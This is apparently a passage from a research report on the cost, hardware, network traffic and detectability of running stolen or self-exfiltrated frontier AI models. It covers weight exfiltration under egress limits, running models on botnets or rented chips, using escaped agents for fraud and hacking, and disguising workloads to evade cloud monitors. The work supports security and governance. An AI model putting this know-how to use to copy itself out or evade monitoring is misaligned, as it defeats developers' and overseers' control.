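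The agent counts are based on SemiAnalysis' estimates of how many sessions each tested configuration served at that speed, about 7 for the B300s and 171 for the GB300s. The counts in the two largest rows are scaled up from these estimates. The GB300 test may have used fewer than 72 chips, in which case a full rack would run more than 171 sessions.

Three billion tokens a day is consistent with seven agents each sending a request roughly every 28 seconds, at about 142,000 tokens per request. The machine has processed most of those tokens before. Together, the agents write only about 10 million tokens a day, or some seven million words.

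#### Counting agents differently

Other published figures give far more agents per chip. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, benchmarks how many coding agents a system can serve at a set speed. From its results, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200. At the GB300 rate, a rack would run over 4,000 agents instead of 170, and 10,000 chips would run more than half a million.

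The conditions explain most of this gap. The benchmark used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and agents that needed only 30 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) gives an average of about 27,000 input tokens per request, compared with SemiAnalysis' median of 142,000 for K3.

NVIDIA's headline figure is 61,400 agents per megawatt, but this counts only the accelerators' power. At SemiAnalysis' figure of 2.12 kilowatts per chip, it would be about 27,000. Forkast, a news site, later reported 91,507 per megawatt at a slower speed of 20 tokens a second. All three figures are correct, but a claim that someone could run "thousands of agents" on a given amount of hardware means very little unless it specifies the model, the speed and the length of the agents' histories.

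### What the chips cost to rent

Most unauthorised operators would not pay a large cloud company's ownership cost. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked posted prices at 75 cloud providers. In November the median price of a B300 was $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 when reserved for a longer period. At the on-demand price, eight B300s cost about $54,000 a month, four times the ownership cost. Customers who let the provider reclaim the chips at any time get roughly 46% off recent chips.

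SemiAnalysis gives much lower retail prices, $3.00 an hour for a B300 and $5.00 for a GB300. Sarı takes the median of advertised prices, including those of expensive providers that may sell little at that rate, while SemiAnalysis derives its prices from its own cost model and pricing surveys. Prices also vary widely between sellers, from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour for an H200 in Sarı's data. The $5 in the table is close to both Sarı's reserved price for B300s and SemiAnalysis' retail price for GB300s, so it seems a fair central value.

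Finding chips to rent may be harder than paying for them. Only 10% of the B300 listings that Sarı checked on 5 November were confirmed as available, although the stock status of many listings was unknown. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists even the older H100 as sold out for on-demand customers from February to April 2026. A renter can usually find one machine with eight chips, but anyone who wants 1,000 recent chips at short notice is competing with AI companies that sign contracts months or years ahead.

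### The cost of a task

How much work a deployment can do with its tokens depends on how many each task takes. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post, gives a total of 400,000 to 2 million input tokens for a single task by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. SemiAnalysis' sessions are longer, with twenty requests at the median length already totalling 2.8 million tokens, but SemiAnalysis deliberately left out short sessions.

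At 2 million tokens per task, eight B300s could run about 1,500 tasks a day, and a rack of GB300s about 55,000. Many of these would fail or need repeating, and a "task" may be anything from fixing a small bug to work that would take a programmer an afternoon. The next table shows how the cost of a 2-million-token task changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Cost per million tokens | Cost per task |
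|---|---|---|
| K3 on GB300s, owned, always busy | $0.036 | $0.07 |
| The same, but busy half the time | $0.072 | $0.14 |
| The same, but rented at $5.00 an hour and always busy | $0.078 | $0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s, owned, always busy | $0.009 | $0.02 |
| A 10-trillion-parameter model on GB300s, owned, always busy | $0.13 | $0.26 |
| K3 on B300s, owned, always busy | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| K3 on B300s, rented at $9.32 an hour, always busy | $0.58 | $1.15 |
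| The same, but busy half the time | $1.15 | $2.31 |
| K3 on H200s, owned, always busy | $4.85 | $9.70 |

The choice of hardware affects the cost most, changing it by a factor of more than 100 between H200s and GB300s. On B300s, price and idle time together change the cost by a factor of about eight.

The cost in the row for a 10-trillion-parameter model is scaled in proportion to size and may be too low. K3 has 1.75 times as many parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro but costs about four times as much per token at similar speeds, probably because of memory. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 DeepSeek agents at once on eight B300s, which could cache about 43 million tokens. With K3 loaded, the same machine can cache only about 3 million. An operator with a much larger model would therefore want at least a full rack.

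#### Compared with buying access

A thief could also pay for the same kind of work. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. In SemiAnalysis' illustrative session, 92.6% of the input comes from the cache. At that share, the median request costs an average of about $0.90 per million tokens, so a 2-million-token task would cost about $1.80. Prices have changed since then and newer models may cost more or less, but this estimate still gives a useful order of magnitude.

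Owning a busy GB300 rack costs about 1/25 as much as buying access from the developer. Renting a B300 machine on demand is only slightly cheaper than buying access, and only if the operator keeps it busy more than about 64% of the time.

Saving money on tokens is therefore not a good reason to steal a model and run it on a small scale. But the developer could not see the thief's requests, refuse them or close the account, and the thief could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A model that had copied itself out would have a different reason, since the copy could not keep running without hardware of its own.

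### What would count as useful?

Whether a deployment is useful depends on what its operator wants from it. Three purposes come up often in discussions of stolen and escaped models, and they need very different amounts of hardware.

#### A few agents that pay their own way

In the smallest deployment in the table, seven agents run on eight B300s. If the chips are rented at $5 an hour each, every agent has to earn about $4,200 a month to cover the machine, or $7,800 at the on-demand price. A human programmer can earn that, and if hardware is the only cost considered, there is no obvious reason why a frontier model could not.

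Customers have little reason to pay an unknown seller much more than the developer charges for the same work, because anyone can run K3 or buy access to a closed model. At 90 cents per million tokens, the machine's 3.1 billion tokens a day would be worth about $2,800, or $85,000 a month. That would cover the rent, but only if the agents found enough customers to stay busy for most of every day. An agent that could do work authorised models refuse to do might charge more, and one running on a hijacked server would have almost no costs.

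A rack costs more in total but less per agent, because it runs more than 20 times as many agents on nine times as many chips. At $5 a chip-hour, each agent costs about $1,500 a month.

#### A large fraud or hacking operation

Fraud needs less hardware than its scale suggests because it consists mostly of short conversations. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* covers a one-trillion-parameter model handling requests of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. On GB300s, the model could serve about 1,150 requests at once, at 64 tokens a second each, for about 6 cents per million tokens.

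Suppose a fraudster's model sends a victim 50 messages and rereads an average of 8,000 tokens each time. This uses 400,000 tokens, which cost less than 3 cents at that rate. Victims take minutes or hours to answer, so the model spends very little time on each one, and one rack could keep tens of thousands of conversations going. The deployment in the second row of the table would therefore be more than enough for a large fraud operation, and the one in the first row would be enough for a substantial one.

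Hacking involves long histories and many commands, so it resembles the coding sessions more closely. METR counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If they had all run at the same time on a model like K3, they would have needed about 300 GB300s, which falls between the second and third rows. Those chips would use about 0.6 megawatts and cost about $71,000 to rent for two days at $5 per chip per hour.

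This estimate is rough. The real number of chips could have been much lower, because the agents did not all work at once. It could also have been higher, because OpenAI's research model may be larger than K3 and OpenAI let some agents use unusually large numbers of reasoning tokens. Even so, a two-day attack costs much less than a deployment that has to run for months, and it leaves defenders less time to find the hardware.

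#### Research that rivals a laboratory

Even the largest row, 10,000 GB300s, is far less compute than a frontier lab has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic had 1 million or more, and Elon Musk's company xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. A GB300 does about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100, so 10,000 GB300s are 25,000 H100-equivalents, about 1.5% of what OpenAI had.

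Matching xAI at the low end would take 240,000 GB300s, which would use about 500 megawatts and cost around $400 million a month at the ownership rate. Matching OpenAI's total would take 680,000 chips, 1.4 gigawatts and more than $1.1 billion a month. Both companies have grown since then. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of the two years to the end of 2025, so an outsider would have to spend more every year to avoid falling further behind.

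AI companies don't use all of this for research, because much of it serves customers. But research needs chips for experiments as well as for the agents that plan them. The 24,000 agents in the last row would leave no chips for training, and halving their number would free only 5,000 chips for experiments.

A smaller effort could still be useful to whoever ran it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, only four times the number in the last row. Researchers can also do a good deal with small experiments, for example on making training more efficient or distilling a large model into a smaller one. A few thousand chips might let a capable model improve itself or its tools somewhat, without catching up with the company that built it.

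#### The world's supply of accelerators

The smaller deployments would take a tiny share of the world's accelerators. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running. Eight B300s equal about 20 H100s, or one-millionth of the total sold. A rack is about nine-millionths, and 10,000 GB300s are about an eighth of one percent. The stock roughly tripled in 2025 and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, so these shares have probably since shrunk by about two-thirds.

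More than half of the running chips probably belonged to organisations other than OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta. These chips served cloud companies' other customers, smaller AI developers, and the systems that choose advertisements and videos. An operator who needs only eight or 72 accelerators could get them from any of thousands of organisations, and this would not be detectable in global chip sales. Only a deployment large enough to compete with the leading laboratories would take a noticeable share of the supply, and it would need a site comparable to the largest that Epoch AI tracks, which each have about 1 gigawatt of computing equipment.

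## What network traffic would it create, and could it run on scattered machines?

Deploying a large model creates three kinds of network traffic: the initial transfer of the weights to the new site, the text that passes between the model and its users, and the intermediate results that the accelerators exchange. The table gives rough amounts for Kimi K3, assuming it writes 10,000 tokens a second.

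| Traffic | Amount | Where it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the weights | 1.56 TB, once for each new site | Out of the developer's network and into the new site |
| Text for users | About 0.3 megabits per second (Mbps) | The site's internet connection |
| Results exchanged between accelerators | Roughly 370 gigabits per second (Gbps) | Normally inside one server or rack |

### Moving the weights out

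K3's files contain about 12.5 trillion bits, so sending them takes about 3.5 hours at 1 Gbps, or 35 hours at 100 Mbps. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that links inside modern data centres carry 400 Gbps or more. At that speed, the transfer would take half a minute, so a developer that doesn't restrict its outgoing traffic may have almost no time to react.

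The transfer is much less conspicuous at the receiving end. Anyone who legitimately runs K3 downloads the same 1.56 TB, and an internet provider can't see which model an encrypted download contains. The developer's network is the best place to catch a theft because few legitimate tasks require sending terabytes out of the machines that hold the weights.

#### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights gives defenders an advantage that they don't have when protecting emails or passwords. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed capping the total data that can leave the servers holding a model. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, give the example of a single wire that carries at most 100 gigabytes (GB) a day. An intruder with full control of the accelerators still can't send more than that. The shortest possible time for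 a theft over the network is:

days needed = size of the weights ÷ daily limit

For K3 and a limit of 100 GB a day, this is 15.6 days.

But customers' answers have to leave too. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day. At that rate, a model of K3's size could leave in just over a day and a half. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes (kB), which makes 3 TB for 100 million users. A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* suggests 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day, and points out that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 refers to "multi-terabyte model weights".

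An intruder could not use the whole allowance, because customers would notice if their answers stopped arriving. If only a tenth of the traffic could be diverted unnoticed, the time needed would rise from a day and a half to about 16 days. But images and audio raise the limit again. By Brown and colleagues' figures, one image a day for each user multiplies the outgoing data by about 50, and half an hour of speech by about 1,000. They suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and voice, so that the servers with the valuable weights send only text.

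Compressing the text lets the developer set a lower limit on traffic. The developer can run the same small language model at both ends of the connection to predict the large model's answers, and send only the information needed to correct the predictions. Early tests with small open models got below one bit per token, compared with about 32 bits for ordinary text. One copy of the small model has to sit outside the protected area, so the developer should use a model whose loss it could accept.

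A longer transfer helps the developer only if someone is looking for the intruder. If the developer has a constant 5% chance of detecting the intruder each day, a transfer lasting 15.6 days gives a 55% chance of detection. At 0.1% a day, the rate Brown and colleagues assume for a careful intruder, the chance is only about 1.5%. Nobody has published a measured rate for a real laboratory, so outsiders can't easily judge how much protection a particular limit provides.

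Anthropic is the clearest example of a laboratory that says it uses such limits. Its *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes more than 100 security measures, including "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that restrict the rate of outgoing traffic and can block unusual transfers. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. It is less clear whether OpenAI, Google and other developers have comparable limits.

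Even with limits on volume, an intruder could hide data inside answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al., 2025) proposes a check for this. A model's output follows a known process, so a verifier can calculate how likely the real model was to produce each token. The method allows for legitimate variation caused by small differences in hardware arithmetic. Hiding data makes the output differ from what the model would have written, so the check limits how much an intruder can hide without being noticed.

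#### Compression and watermarks

Brown and colleagues also find that compressing the weights shortens the time that limits on outgoing data can buy.

The same paper tests a forensic watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its own weights after a theft. The mark has 128 bits and can record when and where the developer made that copy of the weights. The researchers encoded it with an error-correcting code and spread it thinly across many weights in one layer, which took about a tenth of a second on an Nvidia A100. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the code recovered the whole mark.

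This measure requires few resources and seems worth adopting, but the test was fairly undemanding. A serious effort to retrain a stolen model could use far more than 1.2 million tokens, and the researchers did not test deliberate removal. Reading the mark also requires the weights, so it could help investigators who seize a server prove which copy leaked, but it wouldn't help them find the server.

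### Text for users and agents

A token is about four bytes of plain text, so 10,000 tokens a second is 40 kB a second, or 0.32 Mbps. Brown and colleagues assume 5 Mbps for high-definition video, more than 15 times as much. Encryption and sending a few tokens at a time add overhead, but even a tenfold increase would look ordinary on a business connection.

Agents can create more traffic because they resend their whole history with every request. If the harness runs at a different site from the model and nothing shortens those messages, eight B300s handling 3.1 billion tokens a day would exchange about 12 GB of text a day, an average of just over 1 Mbps. A rack of 72 GB300s handling 111 billion tokens a day would average about 41 Mbps. If the harness runs next to the model, most of this text never crosses the internet.

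Volume is therefore a poor signal, but the pattern of connections might still attract attention:

- A server that normally contacts a few known machines starts accepting long encrypted connections from many unfamiliar ones.
- Incoming traffic greatly exceeds outgoing traffic, because agents' requests are far longer than the replies. Most web servers send more than they receive.
- Replies arrive as a steady trickle of small packets, at roughly the speed at which a model writes.
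- The agents' own actions, such as scanning networks or trying many logins, come from an address that has no reason to do so.

The first three patterns also fit a company that has just installed a legitimate AI service, so an outside observer would get many false alarms. The organisation that owns the server can more easily rule these out because it should know whether it installed one. The agents' behaviour is probably the most useful signal. In the OpenAI incident, a network scan and an overloaded download service both triggered alerts, but nobody reported noticing the text going to and from the models.

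### Traffic between accelerators

Each layer of a model turns a long list of numbers representing the current token into a new list. If the next layer is on another machine, the new list has to be sent there. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the list has 12,288 numbers and takes up about 24 kB at 16 bits per number, according to *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023). That is about 6,000 times the size of the token's text.

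Engineers have two main ways to divide a model that is too large for one chip. With tensor parallelism, every chip holds a slice of every layer, and the chips must combine their partial results, usually twice per layer, before the model can continue. With pipeline parallelism, each machine holds several complete, consecutive layers and passes a single list of numbers to the next machine.

The 370 Gbps in the table assumes tensor parallelism and lists as long as GPT-3's. K3 has 93 layers, so each token would need 186 exchanges of 24 kB, or about 4.6 megabytes (MB) in total. At 10,000 tokens a second, that comes to about 370 Gbps, more than a million times the text traffic. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because K3's lists may be shorter and its operator can also divide the experts among the chips.

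Delay is an even bigger problem than volume. Chips in one rack exchange results in millionths of a second, but a message between two homes may take 30 milliseconds. With 186 exchanges per token, those messages would add about 5.6 seconds to each token. Operators therefore keep tensor parallelism inside one server or tightly connected rack, where an internet provider can't see the traffic.

*DeServe* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vLLM software stopped with an error when running tensor parallelism between data centres on opposite sides of the United States. The researchers attributed the error to either the delay or too little bandwidth. Pipeline parallelism did work over that distance, and all the systems described below for running models over the internet rely on it.

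### Running K3 over home connections

A botnet might give an operator thousands of consumer machines, but no single one could hold K3. Powerful gaming graphics cards often have 24 GB of memory, so the weights would fill at least 65 of them, with no room left for conversations. The computation for each token has to pass through all 65 in turn. If each hop between machines takes 30 ms, a token takes about two seconds and a 2,000-token answer takes about 65 minutes.

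The estimate of 65 machines is optimistic because K3's files average 16.8 GB per layer, so a 24 GB card, or even a 32 GB one, can hold only one complete layer. The pipeline systems described below assign whole layers to machines, which would mean about 93 machines, 2.8 seconds per token and an hour and a half for the same answer.

This would be very slow for agents. The 65-machine version would take about 14 minutes to write the 444 tokens of a median coding request, compared with six seconds at the speed used in the cost estimates. A session with 20 such requests would take almost five hours, plus the time needed to read new files.

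The machines also have to stay on. If each one is available 99% of the time, and they fail independently, all 65 are available at once only 52% of the time. An operator would need spare copies of every part of the model, and each failure would interrupt the answers in progress. Owners who switch off their infected computers would disrupt the deployment even if they never discovered it.

### What researchers have measured

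Petals, an early system for running language models on volunteers' computers, shows that scattered machines can run a large model. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning* describes a test in which Petals ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on 14 servers with graphics cards across Europe and North America. The system produced 0.83 tokens a second for one user.

In controlled tests of Petals on three A100s, cutting the connection from 1 Gbps to 100 Mbps lowered the speed only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens a second. Adding a 100 ms round-trip delay lowered it to 1.23. The same chips in one server, with Nvidia's fast links between them, produced 2.46. A single conversation sends little data at a time, so delay slows it more than limited bandwidth does.

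Petals can also recover from failures. In a test with a smaller version of BLOOM, divided among four graphics cards in one machine, the researchers made 1% of transfers fail. A conventional system that restarted after every failure fell from 17.1 tokens a second to 0.18. Petals slowed less, from 11.4 to 3.4, because the user's computer kept a record that a replacement machine could use to rebuild the lost results. A pipeline of 65 machines would make many more transfers for each token, any of which could fail.

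#### What batching recovers

Newer systems reduce idle time by working on many conversations at once. While the results for one group of conversations travel to the next machine, the first machine starts on another group. Wu and colleagues arranged the groups to fill the waiting time and moved stored conversation data to ordinary memory when it didn't fit on the accelerators.

In tests with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, total output was 445 tokens a second within one region and 434 between the US coasts, where a message took about 58 ms. It was still 443 with a simulated delay of 256 ms. The output of vLLM's ordinary pipeline fell from 89 tokens a second to 37 over the same coast-to-coast link.

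These figures are totals for many answers processed together. Each answer still has to pass through all the machines once for every token, so batching works much better for processing many documents than for an agent that needs each result before choosing its next action. The experiment also used data-centre machines, whose connections are faster and more reliable than those in most homes.

Reducing the number of hops between machines helps more than spreading the work widely. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) served a 32-billion-parameter model on seven consumer graphics cards in separate data centres, with an average delay of 10 ms. Its scheduler uses as few machines as possible for each copy of the model, because an extra stage adds more communication time than it saves in computing time. The system handled up to 0.40 requests a second, 3.6 times as many as an older system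 in the same test.

*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts typical home links at 20 to 500 Mbps, which makes communication 500 to 2,000 times slower than inside a cluster. Its system, BloomBee, losslessly compresses the results that machines exchange and overlaps sending with computing. With a 30-billion-parameter model on three graphics cards, BloomBee produced 67 tokens a second over 20 Mbps links, 1.76 times as many as Petals.

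BloomBee was also run on one card each in California, New Jersey and Canada, where it produced 108 tokens a second across 32 simultaneous answers, or about 3.4 for each answer. That is fast enough for some purposes, but the model was roughly a hundredth of K3's size and needed only three machines.

#### What speculative decoding recovers

Speculative decoding reduces the number of trips between machines by checking several drafted tokens at once, but the machines have to send the results for every drafted token, including those that the large model later rejects. In the BloomBee tests, it raised total output by 12.5% on a 45 Gbps connection and by only 1% at 500 Mbps. At 250 Mbps it reduced output from 95 tokens a second to 75, even though the system discarded unpromising drafts early.

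Those tests used batches of 32 conversations, which multiplied the extra data. One patient user might gain more from speculation. If the 65 machines had 100 Mbps links, checked eight drafted tokens at a time and accepted three, the 2,000-token answer would take a little over half an hour. Speculation shortens one answer, but it uses bandwidth that batching needs to produce many answers.

#### How much could the 65 machines produce?

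Bandwidth limits how many tokens the chain can process. A 100 Mbps link can carry about 500 lists of GPT-3's length each second, one for each new token, so the chain could process at most 44 million new tokens a day, including the tokens it reads. The single machine with eight B300s processes 3.1 billion tokens a day, but only about 230 million are new if 92.6% come from its cache, as in SemiAnalysis' example session. By this estimate, the 65 home machines together could do about a fifth of the work of that one server. Shorter lists and compression might raise that severalfold, while 20 Mbps links would cut it by a factor of five.

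Using each home's full upload capacity would also be conspicuous. Each home would upload about 1 TB a day on a 100 Mbps link, or 216 GB on a 20 Mbps link, and the owner might well notice the slow connection. Handling one conversation at a time would cut this to about 1 GB a day per home, but the whole chain would then produce only one token every two seconds.

In either case, each machine would still regularly exchange data with the same neighbours, and the machines would have to share which layers they hold and how busy they are. In Parallax, each machine publishes its measurements every one to two seconds. A provider that carries traffic for many of the homes might recognise this pattern, although games, file sharing and legitimate volunteer computing also produce regular connections.

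Smaller models make scattered machines much more practical. K2-Horizon's weights take up 190 GB at four bits each, so they would fit on eight 24 GB cards, though leaving room for conversations might take ten. If each token needed ten network hops of 30 ms, the model could write about three tokens a second and finish a 2,000-token answer in ten minutes. A model small enough for one card avoids the problem, since the machines don't need to exchange results. The network is therefore a strong obstacle to running the largest models on home computers, but a weak one for small models.

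### Why training tolerates delay better

Researchers can train a model over slow connections because the sites involved can communicate rarely. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine what they have learned. In newer versions, the sites keep training while they exchange updates. Running a model over slow connections is harder because the model needs each token before it can write the next.

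Rahman simulated training at sites with 100 Mbps connections and a 100 ms delay. The delay had no significant effect because sending an update took much longer than 100 ms. Training at scattered sites cost about three times as much as training at one site. The training of Covenant-72B, a real example, supports part of the simulation. The machines spent 94.5% of their time computing, and the developers compressed the updates 146-fold with a negligible loss of quality.

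The cost rises steeply for larger projects, because combining updates from many copies becomes less efficient. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need about $31 million of hardware at 34 sites, while a run ten times larger would need $3.8 billion at more than 4,700 sites. These are extrapolations from published experiments, and Rahman considers most of them pessimistic. The simulated models have at most 250 billion parameters, less than a tenth of K3's size, partly because each site has limited memory.

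Rahman's sites are also very different from a home with one graphics card. Each has the computing power of up to 16 H100s. Some of the simulations use GH200 accelerators, and 16 of those would have about 2.3 TB of memory, enough for a complete copy of K3. An operator with several such sites would have no reason to split the model between them, so the heavy traffic between accelerators would never reach the internet.

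## What can a cloud provider tell about the work its customers run?

A cloud provider can usually tell when a customer is running a large AI model, but it is much harder to find out which model it is or whether the customer has any right to it.

### Readings that providers already have

Providers record a good deal without opening customers' files, mainly to bill customers and keep the machines working. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers to describe what they collect. The table lists the main readings, with an estimate of what each would show for one copy of K3 on eight B300s.

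| Reading | Do providers collect it? | One copy of K3 on eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | One machine, rented around the clock |
| Power | Yes, for maintenance | Up to 1.4 kilowatts per chip |
| Network volume | Yes, and some charge for it | A 1.56 TB download, then about 12 GB of text a day if the agents' harness runs elsewhere |
| Utilisation and memory of each chip | Some do | More than 200 GB in use on every chip |
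| Code, data and weights | No | Unknown |

A customer can hardly falsify the first row, because the provider allocates the chips. The other readings depend partly on how the customer's software behaves, but changing that behaviour usually slows the software down.

What a provider can measure also depends on the type of rental. A customer who rents a virtual machine controls only the software inside it, so the provider can take readings from outside. A customer who rents a whole physical machine may control the software that reports the chips' readings, in which case the provider has to rely on its own power meters, network equipment and billing records.

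None of these readings is suspicious in itself, because legitimate copies of K3 produce them too.

### What encryption hides

Customers commonly encrypt their stored files and network traffic, but the chips have to work on unencrypted weights, so someone who controls the host machine could in principle read the weights from memory. Providers rarely do this. According to Heim and colleagues, they open customer data without permission only when they need to keep the service running or the law compels them.

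Confidential computing largely removes that option. The processor keeps the customer's code and data in a protected area (a trusted execution environment) that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Nvidia's H100 supports this, as do recent server processors from AMD and Intel. A court order could let a provider inspect an ordinary customer's weights, but if the customer uses confidential computing, the provider might have nothing readable to hand over.

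The provider would still know how many chips the customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they use. Protected areas may also leak more than their designers intended. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues point out in *TDXRay* that most confidential deployments exclude side channels, such as traces of a processor's internal activity, from the threats they defend against. But a provider that used those traces to learn what its confidential customers were running would defeat the protection it had sold them, so it could hardly monitor them this way routinely.

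### Telling training from other work

Most research on recognising AI work from hardware readings tries to detect training, because proposed AI rules often apply to large training runs. The broadest test so far is Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They sampled nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speeds. Nvidia's chips report all nine without slowing the work.

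The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as rendering, scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. For each half-minute of readings, a program calculated 166 statistics, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A classifier of 400 decision trees then used these statistics to predict whether the chip was training a model.

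It was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else.

Training stands out because it involves more steps than inference and repeats them in a regular cycle. The chips run a batch of text through the model to get its predictions (the forward pass), work backwards to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass), and then update the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens uses roughly three times as much energy as inference.

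A single snapshot is not enough to distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari compared the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in 286 configurations of non-training work, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. The classifier therefore has to use changes in the readings over several seconds.

The classifier also needs training examples from a variety of chips. One trained on eight types of GPU recognised undisguised work on the ninth more than 99% of the time, while one trained on a single consumer card often got less than half right on data-centre chips. A large provider could collect examples from its own fleet, but a small one might have to get them from others.

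#### When the customer disguises the work

About half of the training runs were disguised to look like something else. The 98.2% figure includes them, but the classifier had already learned from other runs that used the same kinds of disguise. A fairer test is to leave one kind of disguise out of the examples the classifier learns from, then test the classifier on that kind. Across 20 kinds, it detected 92.2% of the training on average. Detection fell to 43% for the hardest kind, which was designed by someone who had studied how the classifier worked.

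Once the classifier had been given examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. The detection rate also stayed above 99% when training ran on several chips in one machine, because the chips' coordination left another pattern. However, the largest machine tested had eight chips, and real data centres run a wider range of work than the researchers could reproduce.

Readings from outside the chip can do better. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

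They then recorded training under four disguises. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of them without having seen examples of those disguises. Under the fourth it detected 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and adding a rule that looked for one brief step of training raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so they would be expensive to use on a large project.

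A probe is useful mainly because software on the machine can't forge its readings. This matters most to an outside inspector who doesn't trust the data centre's owner. A provider monitoring its own customers usually needs it less, although it would help with customers who control a whole machine. The equipment doesn't have to be very fast, since accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers kept one sample in 256. But all the recordings came from a single chip, and nobody has shown that the results hold for thousands of chips.

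### A stolen model looks like any other inference

A stolen model does inference, as K3 does for thousands of legitimate users, so even a perfect version of these classifiers would label the work "inference" and raise no alarm. If the thief retrained the model slightly, for example to remove its safeguards, the classifier might notice the training, but many ordinary customers also retrain models slightly.

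Some tools can distinguish between kinds of inference. Rahman and Tajdari report that a system called Wave identified families of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy. Wave reads detailed counters inside the chip through a debugging tool, which made the work take 13 to 54 times as long. That slowdown is too great for any provider to run Wave continuously on paying customers' jobs.

The code that accompanies *Wave* (2026) tests whether a running model is as large as the customer claims. The checks use claimed sizes 25% above or below the real one, on two consumer GPUs and an H100. The test could expose a customer who declared a small model and ran a very large one, though measuring memory use might reveal that more easily. It would not expose a customer who declared K3 and ran a stolen model with about as many parameters.

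A provider can also look for any departure from the work a customer has declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU while it was idle and while a small language model processed and generated text. A monitor trained only on these recordings flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds.

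This is closer to what would be needed to find stolen models, because the monitor requires no examples of the forbidden work. But the forbidden work in the test was always training, and the declared model had only 168 million parameters. Nobody knows whether the monitor would detect one large language model running in place of another.

The results also depend on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which made the mistake obvious. With other flaws in the recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms. Testing the monitor on known training workloads can reveal some of these silent failures, but not all.

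#### Extra work inside a legitimate job

An intruder might also use spare capacity on machines that a legitimate customer has rented. The provider could then compare the power they draw with the work the customer reports. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much extra work such a comparison could miss. In simplified form:

largest hidden work = (declared work × uncertainty in its energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

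The uncertainty is large because the energy needed for one operation depends on the numbers involved, their format, the chip's voltage and where the data sits in memory. On Nvidia's A100 chips, the formula gave a worst case for hidden work of 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for the declared type of work. The researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. It is therefore hard to tell from a power meter alone whether a busy machine is doing extra work.

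The limit fell to 0.059 when the inspector could rerun the declared work and observe the chip's operating settings. Across 1,000 accelerators, that is still the work of 59 chips, enough to run seven eight-chip copies of K3 if newer chips behave like A100s. Each copy's weights would also take up more than a terabyte of memory, so memory readings may be the better clue for a large model.

### Could anything identify the model?

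Several kinds of evidence could link a running system to a particular model, but the strongest kinds need access that providers don't normally have.

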